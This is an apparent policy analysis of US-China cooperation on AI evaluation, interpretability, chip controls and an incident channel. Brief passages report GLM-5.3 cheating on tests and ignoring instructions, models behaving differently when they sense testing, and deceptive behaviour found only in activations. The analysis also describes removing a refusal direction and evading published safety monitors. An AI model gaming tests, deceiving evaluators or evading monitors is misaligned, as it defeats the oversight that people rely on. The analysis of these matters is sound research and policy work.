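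Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own results on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Once the weights were public, none of these testers needed Z.ai's permission. Although Z.ai is on the Entity List, the American testers needed no export licence to download the weights, because the weights were coming into the United States.

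### What a Chinese institute would need to do the same

A Chinese institute can't test the leading American models this way, because most of them are closed. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. An institute that got around the companies' restrictions on Chinese users would still have only ordinary customers' access, with all the safeguards on.

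CAISI has much better access. It measured the abilities of three American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers place around a model. A test through a customer account would run with those filters on and understate what the same model can do, so the two sets of scores would not be comparable.

This imbalance bothers Chinese experts. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls for mutual exchange on evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also favours technical exchanges on evaluation, and joint or parallel exercises. CAISI's reports are unlikely to win them over, because they measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, and CAISI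 listed censorship among DeepSeek's problems in its first evaluation. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese scientist could reasonably see them as part of the competition.

### The international network, and other places to meet

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not one of its ten members, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

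The network has run three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, the institutes tested models in several languages and compared AI graders with human ones. In the third, they tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. UK AISI names nine participants in the third exercise, and neither China nor the United States is among them.

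The institutes used these exercises mainly to test methods, and the models' scores mattered less. Two countries that distrust each other's scores could run similar exercises. The network's latest round of work was a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It produced no new scores but coincided with the publication of the network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The members plan to work on agents next.

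The guide is public, so China could follow it without joining the network. Joining would be harder, because CAISI (2026) says it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", and members may not want to show China everything they show each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the British and American institutes withhold some kinds of information even from their allies in the network and decide on others case by case.

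American and Chinese experts do meet in other settings. Bucknall and colleagues note that the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* brought together 30 countries, including the United States and China. Such reports review research and set priorities, but their contributors don't test models together. Experts from both countries could go further through a standards body by agreeing on how to run and report a test, since US export rules don't restrict qualifying work on published standards.

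A third country could also test models from both sides with the same equipment. Britain already includes Chinese and American models in its tests, and Singapore might be more acceptable to Beijing. Singapore's institute has done joint work on agents, including a test with South Korea's institute. It would still need the American companies' cooperation to test their closed models with the safeguards removed.

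### Two hundred tasks and two totals

In the simplest exchange, both sides can keep their models private. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each run the same 200 tasks at home on a model from their own country. The tasks are harmless proxies for hacking skills, such as finding a planted fault in a toy program. The institutes share only their total successes, 60 for one and 90 for the other.

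For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

- 60 out of 200 is 30%. The standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.032, so the interval runs from 23.6% to 36.4%.
- 90 out of 200 is 45%. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.035, so the interval runs from 38.1% to 51.9%.
- The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.032² + 0.035²) = 0.048, which gives an interval from 5.6 to 24.4 points.

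The last calculation assumes that the two results are independent, but both models faced the same tasks. The width of the interval depends on how many tasks only one of the models solved. If the stronger model solved everything the weaker one did, the interval narrows to between 10.1 and 19.9 points. If they had no successes in common, it widens to between 3.2 and 26.8. The totals don't show how many tasks both models solved, but the interval excludes zero in every case.

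So if both institutes reported honestly, the gap is probably not due to which tasks happened to be in the set. But it doesn't show that the second model is more dangerous, because its institute may have worked harder on the prompts or allowed the model more computing. One institute may also have translated the tasks, which can change a model's behaviour, as Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns. And a model that finds faults in toy programs may be unable to attack a real network.

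Adjusting prompts on the same tasks the institutes report is another problem, because the prompts may then suit only those tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score. If the institutes kept 60 of their 200 tasks and scored 18 and 27, the percentages would be the same as before, but the interval for the difference would run from −2.1 to 32.1 points, so chance could explain the gap. The institutes would do better to write extra tasks for practice and keep all 200 for the final run.

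The United States and China should agree beforehand on each test's language, number of attempts, computing limit and grader. Two software packages for running evaluations, Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute and Moonshot from Singapore, would let both sides use the same code.

### Fixing the test in advance with a hash

Each institute also needs to know that the other has not altered the test after seeing the results. An institute could, for example, quietly drop ten tasks that its own model had failed. Publishing a hash beforehand prevents this:

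1. The authors put the tasks, correct answers and scoring rules in a file, together with a long random number.
2. They compute the file's hash and publish it before anyone runs the test.
3. Both institutes receive the file on the day of the test, run it and report their totals.
4. Anyone who later receives the file can compute the hash again. If a single character has changed, the two hashes will not match.

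With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file and check each guess against the published hash.

The task writers may not want to release all the tasks afterwards, since developers could train on them. They can hash each task separately, with its own random number, and reveal only a few. The institutes can protect their results in the same way. Each publishes separate hashes of its 200 transcripts (the full records of what its model did), and the other chooses 20 at random to inspect. If an institute had falsified 20 of the 200, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

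A hash does not show that the tasks were fair or that nobody leaked them. It also would not expose an institute that told its model to fail and then handed over genuine transcripts of the failures.

### Cheating, test awareness and training to the test

Some critics doubt that test results mean much. Models can earn points without doing the task, such as by looking up answers online or disabling the check that would catch a mistake. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec (2026) describes how it reached some of its results in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

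Evaluators can cut off internet access, isolate the test computer and search the transcripts for cheating. This works within one laboratory, but an institute that receives only the total number of successes has to trust that the other side took these steps. Both institutes could therefore also report how many successes they discarded and why. Because the tasks are harmless, they could show each other the doubtful transcripts without revealing much.

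Deliberate deception by a government is harder to deal with. A government might make its model look weak to avoid alarm, or strong to impress customers. The exchange can't rule this out as long as each side tests its own model, so neither should rely on the totals for an arms-control promise. The totals are still useful for comparing methods, since a government gains little by lying about how a harmless task should be scored.

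A model may also notice that someone is testing it and behave differently. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any sign of this, but a model that never mentions the test may still have recognised it. More realistic tasks help but don't yet fully solve the problem. The two sides could remove obvious clues from their tests and compare how their models behave. Neither would have to reveal anything about its models' design, and both need a solution for their own tests.

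The GLM-5.2 results give some support to the objection that a shared test becomes a training target. The model trailed the best American model by 14 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 38 on the private PortBench. Z.ai may have trained on material close to the public test, as any developer might. But PortBench may also be harder, and scores can't differ as much on an easier test where both models do well.

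The usual remedy is to keep tasks secret. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, says that evaluators would have to hold back a large proportion of a test set to reduce the problem substantially, because developers can generate new training material from the part they see. But secrecy is difficult when each side runs the test on its own computers, because the institute running it has to see the tasks. The two countries could write new tasks for every round and retire the old ones. That takes more work than reusing a test, though harmless tasks are easier to write than realistic problems about weapons.

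### What Washington has offered

On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He said a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen a week later would advance their dialogue on AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which carries a Reuters report of the speech, he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

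This was an expectation, not yet an agreement, and the reported remarks don't specify an agency, a method or a date. "Best practices" probably means procedures, since Bessent did not offer to share test questions or models. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a similar exchange in July, centred on testing protocols and red-teaming.

On the American side, NIST has published guidance on automated benchmarks and statistics, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies. Chinese scientists can already read all of it, so a meeting would be more useful if officials brought the people who run the tests and asked them where the written guidance had failed. The Chinese side could, for example, explain what Z.ai's security partners checked during the two weeks before the company released GLM-5.3's weights, and what result would have delayed the release further.

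### Methods, results and access

Evaluation methods do best on the four-question test. Sharing them with China usually requires no licence, unless the material is private and the recipient, like Z.ai, is on the Entity List. Detailed elicitation techniques are the methods most likely to help a rival. Bessent's statement suggests that the US government will allow at least a limited exchange, and Chinese experts have asked for one. If relations worsen, each side keeps the methods it has learned.

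**Results** need more care. A table of totals contains no controlled technology, and China's data rules should let an institute send it abroad. If the totals are published, nobody has to choose a recipient. But a rival can learn how strong a model is from a high score on attack tasks, and criminals can learn which model to try from a low score on safeguards. Evaluators can share attack results in broad terms and withhold details of safeguard results until the developer has fixed the problem. With an open-weight model, a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. China's rule on undisclosed software flaws also causes difficulty if a model finds a new flaw during a test. ExploitBench largely avoids this because it uses 41 flaws that already have patches.

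American companies won't give Chinese researchers access to their models, mainly because they fear distillation, more than because of export law. A model without its safeguards would also reveal abilities that ordinary customers never see. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". Chinese developers have already given everyone access to their models by publishing the weights, and Washington can't lose access to the models it has downloaded.

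Technology may eventually allow something in between. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a model's owner needs to keep the model private and its evaluator needs to keep the questions private. It finds that current methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. According to NIST, CAISI agreed in March 2026 to work on the problem with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software is meant to let people run evaluations without exposing either side's secrets. If the software proves reliable in evaluations between American organizations, an institute in Singapore could try it on a closed American model with questions written in Shanghai. The American company would have to agree, and it would probably want to know first what kind of questions they were.

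## Interpretability research across the divide

Evaluators can work from a model's answers, but interpretability researchers also need its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Two studies found evidence of censorship in DeepSeek's models using only the models' outputs. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that tended to make the company's R1 model censor itself. V3 censored 1,344 of its replies, or 13.4%. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 often-censored topics. In nearly every case, more of the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning than in the answer. Something seems to filter material between the two, but the comparison can't show where in the model this happens or whether switching it off would restore the missing material. Researchers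 with the model's weights can investigate both questions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes models whose deceptive behaviour ordinary tests had missed but other researchers could detect from the activations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) worries that Chinese open-weight models, which American companies already use widely, may also behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

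### From activations to a tested feature

A common tool for this work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for seven of its models in May 2026, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Qwen-Scope*. One of the models is Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) in 36 layers, or successive stages of computation. For this model, the method works as follows:

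1. *Record the activations.* Researchers run text through the model. At each layer, every token produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*.
2. *Train the autoencoder.* It takes in *h* and computes a much longer list of about 65,000 numbers, one for each "feature". It keeps only the 50 or 100 largest and tries to rebuild *h* from them. Training reduces the difference between *h* and the rebuilt list. The result is a dictionary in which each feature has its own direction, *d*, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers.
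3. *Work out what a feature stands for.* Researchers compare texts that have some property with texts that lack it, and pick the features whose average activity differs most. Alternatively, they collect passages that strongly activate a feature and ask another language model what the passages have in common. This produces a hypothesis, such as "this feature goes with Chinese text".
4. *Test the hypothesis by intervention.* While the model is writing, researchers replace *h* with *h* + α*d*. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. They then compare the new answer with the original.

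In one example, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. Feature 6159 was highly active in the faulty answer, and weakening it kept the answer in English. A larger test provided stronger evidence by comparing features. Weakening the feature for the unwanted language reduced such lapses, while weakening the feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference.

A feature's label can still be misleading. The team found features that made a model repeat itself endlessly, but the same features were active when a user asked the model to repeat a question. They seem to represent repetition in general rather than the fault the researchers were looking for.

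A customer of a closed model can neither record its activations nor change them.

### What each side does with the other's models

Scientists in both countries already do this kind of work on each other's open-weight models. In 2025 the American company Goodfire trained and published two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes an experiment in which Goodfire asked R1 to multiply 1,024 by 2 and strengthened a feature for division. At some strengths, R1 divided instead.

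In February 2025, a Fudan University team in Shanghai released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, on R1's outputs. Anyone can browse the features on Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* (2025) page. The Qwen team also tried one of its training methods on American models from Google and Meta. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 SAEs trained on two Google models and one from Alibaba, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added another public set of SAEs for Qwen3 that June.

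WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that about 3%, or roughly 150, involved both American and Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Llama, an American model family, was important to more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and more than 60 papers by American authors used Qwen, a Chinese one. On these figures, which cover all subjects, scientists used these two families of the other country's models about as often as they wrote papers together.

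Replication would be a good reason to write more joint papers. Barez and colleagues list instability as a known problem of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because training runs that start from different random numbers can produce different features. Groups in Pittsburgh and Shanghai could each train SAEs on the same open model and publish the features that both found.

Alibaba's terms for Qwen-Scope might cause some friction. They forbid using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for "non-scientific research purposes", or to produce harmful content that violates "socialist core values". They also give the project's owner the final say on how to interpret these rules. An American researcher who weakened a censorship feature and published the uncensored answers would depend on Alibaba to accept the work as scientific research.

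Joint study of a closed frontier model would require the American company to hand over the model's weights or at least its activations. Even activations reveal far more than answers do. A model like Qwen3-8B produces 36 lists of 4,096 numbers for every token, and a rival could probably train a better copy from these than from text alone. If anything, companies are becoming more protective. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from editing Claude's conversation history in ways that could help them extract its reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

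As with evaluations, the company could run the Chinese group's experiment itself, but the group would have to trust the result.

### How many chips the work needs

To run a model at a practical speed, its weights have to fit in the memory of the chips. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs:

- 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000 gigabytes, or 2 terabytes
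- 2,000 ÷ 141 gigabytes per H200 = 14.2, so at least 15 chips

Smaller models and lower precision reduce this quickly:

| Parameters | H200s at 16 bits | H200s at 8 bits | H200s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 15 (2,000 GB) | 8 (1,000 GB) | 4 (500 GB) |
| 671 billion, like R1 | 10 (1,342 GB) | 5 (671 GB) | 3 (336 GB) |
| 35 billion | 1 (70 GB) | 1 (35 GB) | 1 (18 GB) |
| 8 billion | 1 (16 GB) | 1 (8 GB) | 1 (4 GB) |

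These are minimums for the weights alone. Lower precision also changes the model slightly, because it rounds the weights. A team could search for promising features at 4 or 8 bits, but it should repeat the important experiments at the original precision.

Interpretability work needs memory beyond what the model itself uses. An SAE with 65,536 features for one layer of Qwen3-8B has about 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 = 537 million parameters. SAEs for all 36 layers have about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model. Saving the activations from every layer for a billion tokens would take about 295 terabytes at 16 bits. Researchers can avoid much of this by studying a single layer, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* did for each of its models.

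Export controls matter little for work on small models. The largest model in Qwen-Scope has 35 billion parameters, and its weights fit on one H200. A big Chinese company can easily spare even 15 chips. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that Washington approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Few orders had followed by November, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

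A Chinese university would find it harder to buy 15 H200s, but it could try to rent them abroad, because 15 is far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule. It could also use older or Chinese chips, though it would need 32 of them to hold the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits if each had 64 gigabytes of memory.

Time is a bigger constraint for detailed work. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, a more complex relative of SAEs, on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider frontier models out of reach for now. Eight chips running continuously take more than five days to provide a thousand GPU-hours. A university with few chips can reuse what others have trained. Goodfire knew that most independent researchers could not run R1, so its *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* release includes databases of the passages that most strongly activate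 each feature.

### Better models and weaker safeguards

Interpretability can also help developers build better models, and the Qwen team promotes its tools for this purpose. It used features for Chinese during training to stop models from lapsing into Chinese. In the smallest model, the share of answers with such lapses fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the team strengthened repetition features to produce bad examples for the model to learn from. The model's score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary training. Some other scores fell slightly, and Deng and colleagues call the overall effect mixed.

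Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate safety from commercial value. The team looked for safety-related features that its training data never activated, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write most of the new examples to fill the gaps. A model trained on 4,000 new examples and 4,000 existing ones handled 77.75% of test prompts correctly, compared with 71.75% after training on 8,000 existing examples and 78.75% after training on 120,000.

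The improvement from this small set of new examples came entirely from harmless requests, which the model refused 20.5% of the time instead of 34.5%. Harmful prompts succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time instead of 22%, so the result is not the large safety gain it appears to be. A company would want fewer refusals of harmless requests in its products whether or not it cared about safety.

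American researchers have found similar uses. *Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Southern California, used an SAE to capture reasoning abilities from one model and bring them out in another with 1.5 billion parameters.

Withholding research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from China would achieve little, since Alibaba has published its own. It is also unclear how much advantage SAEs give. On AxBench, an earlier benchmark, even simple methods steered models better than SAEs did, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can do better.

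The concern about safeguards is more serious. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Someone with the weights can subtract that direction, much as the Qwen team weakened its feature for Chinese. Barez and colleagues call interpretability "inherently dual-use" and warn that attackers could use a published account of a safety monitor to write prompts that evade it.

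They nevertheless oppose restricting the research, because openness also lets outsiders check results and find hidden failures. They advise researchers to warn developers before publishing detailed weaknesses, and to withhold some findings altogether. This advice is sensible, but it does little for open models, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

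Attackers need interpretability less when a model is open, because they can retrain it or use simple tricks like those that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in Anthropic's tests. A map of the safeguards inside a closed American model would help them much more, so a joint project should not produce one.

### From open models to stronger closed ones

Researchers can rarely learn much about one model from a particular feature found in another. Feature 6159 belongs to one sparse autoencoder for one layer of one model, and the same number elsewhere will refer to something else. Methods transfer more easily, because an American company can read a paper about Qwen and try the technique on its own closed model without telling anyone the result.

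Even methods may need to change for models that reason at length before answering. Researchers usually steer a model from the first word of its reply. Goodfire found that this failed with R1 until the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When the company strengthened some features too much, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent. Goodfire had seen neither effect in models without this kind of reasoning.

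The Qwen team's method for reducing lapses into Chinese may also work less well in larger models. Under the same training conditions, it cut lapses by 72% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters but by only 31% in one with 8 billion. Two models can't establish a trend, but the difference is a reason for caution about expecting similar results in models with a trillion parameters.

An SAE is also a stand-in for part of the model and may reproduce the model's activations in a different way, a problem that more computing won't solve. Failing to find a mechanism for deception in the SAE therefore doesn't show that the model has none. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of a model they examined. They also point out that careful explanations can be incomplete, as happened twice with small networks that had learned a kind of algebra.

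More encouragingly, researchers have adapted steering and several other techniques, with varying success, to models with quite different designs. Strong open models are only months behind the best closed models, so they are probably a fair guide to the closed models of the recent past. A company about to release a stronger model still has to examine that model itself.

### The four questions

Under American export rules, joint interpretability research usually sends no controlled items or knowledge across the border if the teams use published weights and publish their tools. China's rules may soon be the bigger problem. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposals cover deploying models overseas but not access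 through an online service. An American evaluator could therefore keep querying a Chinese model, while an interpretability researcher might lose access to its weights.

The recipient's identity matters only for unpublished work, such as a private sparse autoencoder sent to a laboratory on the Entity List. Zhou reports that by October 2026 the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor added their developers to the list over distillation.

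Joint interpretability research can raise a rival's capability or expose one's own weaknesses. Replicating sparse autoencoder results on a small open model does little of either, because both sides already have the model and the method. Sharing work that improves training reveals more, and sharing the internals of a closed model reveals the most.

Both governments would have to permit this research and keep permitting it, and the outlook is less certain in Beijing than in Washington. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. China's October export-control proposals target top-ranked models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).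 Those are the Chinese models most similar to closed American frontier models.

For now, Beijing seems to want to supervise open releases rather than end them. Days after the proposals, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If Beijing later refused such releases, American researchers would learn less about the frontier each month from the Chinese models they already had.

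## Sharing incident reports, and the official talks behind it

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for warning each other when an AI system is attacking someone's network. Scientists can study a published model's inner workings without either government's help, but these warnings only work if one government sends them and the other believes them. The talks behind the channel began in 2024, stopped for two years and have produced very little in writing.

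### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks between experts since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* credits these talks with helping to prepare the governments' first official session, in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were badly matched, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending diplomats who wanted export controls eased. The meeting stalled, and MacCarthy and Schonander now want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts. Later in 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they held no further official talks on AI risks until 2026.

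When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. It began after about 18 weeks.

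On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and proposed a system to warn of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls were not part of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations are an unusual setting for technical safety talks, because the officials in charge also negotiate tariffs.

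Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later with two nearly identical announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November" in the White House text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed to use its new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

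Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own, AsiaOne reports. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But both accounts come from the American side, and neither mentions a signed text or a way to check compliance.

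It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and by early December neither appeared to have announced that it had happened. They may count the presidents' conversation as the dialogue, but that conversation also covered tariffs, farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in an hour, which left little time for the testing practices Bessent had said he expected to discuss. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or postponed the session. The known results for November are Trump's remark about guardrails and Bessent's account of the military understanding. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

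### Whether safety can be kept apart from chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

That is weak evidence that safety talks can survive a dispute over chips, because Xi had plenty of reasons to see Trump that had nothing to do with AI. China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies and wanted it to go well. The two countries were also negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If Beijing had wanted a low-risk way to protest the chip rule, it could have put off the November dialogue. There is no evidence that it did, but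 without a public record of the session, nobody outside the two governments can rule it out.

Safety is also separate from export controls only within the talks themselves. The Treasury leads the AI talks for Washington, and it helped direct the writing of the November chip rule. After Shenzhen, Bessent defended both in the same interview. He said competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese negotiator who hears both statements from the same person may find it hard to treat safety as a separate subject.

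### Chips for safety

Some of this difficulty would disappear if the two governments stopped pretending that chip exports and AI safety were separate subjects and agreed that the United States would license more chips in return for safety commitments from China.

There is a reasonable argument for easing export controls in exchange for safety commitments. China has wanted relief from the controls since the Geneva talks, and it has little reason to accept something as intrusive as foreign inspectors in its data centres without getting something in return. Washington already licenses some sales of H200 chips without getting any safety commitment. It could license further sales in stages and stop if China broke its commitments. More computing power would also let Chinese laboratories test their models more thoroughly.

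But the chips that run tests can also train models, and the United States can't take back chips it has already delivered. Checking most safety promises depends on verification tools that nobody has built at full scale. China may also be growing less willing to make concessions in exchange for chips. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds up its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind. Beijing would most value the newer chips, which Washington is least willing to sell. Some Americans also see the US lead in AI as a safety measure in itself. According to Lim and Kok, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown to improve safety but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

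Chinese writers start from a different premise. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. Someone who holds that view will probably see the chip controls as an injustice, and may resent having to offer something in return for their removal. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, says that China sees Washington's zero-sum thinking as the main problem, but he still expects cooperation on some common interests. The Chinese experts who wrote around the May summit mostly asked for narrow work on shared risks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework "unrealistic", and in the newsletter's summaries of their views, none of the experts makes access to chips a condition.

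Trading chips for incident warnings would do more harm than good, because it would encourage each government to hold back a warning until it got something in return. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions merely for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They argue that the best protection is for both sides to fear roughly the same things, because then neither needs concessions to take part. They see signs of this in the alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model caused among officials in both countries, and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A chip deal makes more sense for commitments that require China to give something up, such as a limit on training, and those would first need a reliable way to verify compliance.

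### What the governments have and haven't decided about the channel

According to the public texts, a channel will exist. Bessent has added that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Neither the texts nor his statement defines "serious".

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, find that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling. Proposals for this channel differ considerably on which incidents to cover. Karson and Koh would cover sudden events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, which leaves out a model that slowly gets worse. *Incident reporting*, another proposal for a US-China scheme, includes disruptions of critical infrastructure that last more than an hour.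 That threshold is easy to measure, but it could miss an attack that quietly copies files for a month without disrupting anything.

Bessent's wording leaves another gap because it suggests that each government reports on its own country's models. The victim of an attack may notice it long before the developer does, so if an American model attacks a Chinese bank, Beijing may need to warn Washington. Each government should be able to warn the other about any model, including one whose origin nobody yet knows.

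Staffing the talks is also difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI, finds that none is clearly responsible for risk-reduction talks with China, and describes a similar problem in Beijing. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side with technical help from CAISI, and that China's foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. So far the Treasury and He Lifeng have done the negotiating, and neither has engineers on call who could read a model's activity logs.

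Companies are missing too, as Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies points out in Lim and Kok's article. They run the models and usually hold the evidence. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California, New York and China all require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. But New York gives companies about 72 hours, while *Incident reporting* would have the two governments tell each other within 48 hours of the incident. An American company could therefore obey the state law and still report too late for its government to meet the deadline.

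The governments have not said what the recipient of a warning should do, either. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without a common understanding, a technical accident could still look like an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The recipient could at least promise to confirm receipt of the warning and keep someone on the line.

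### A first notice and a later report

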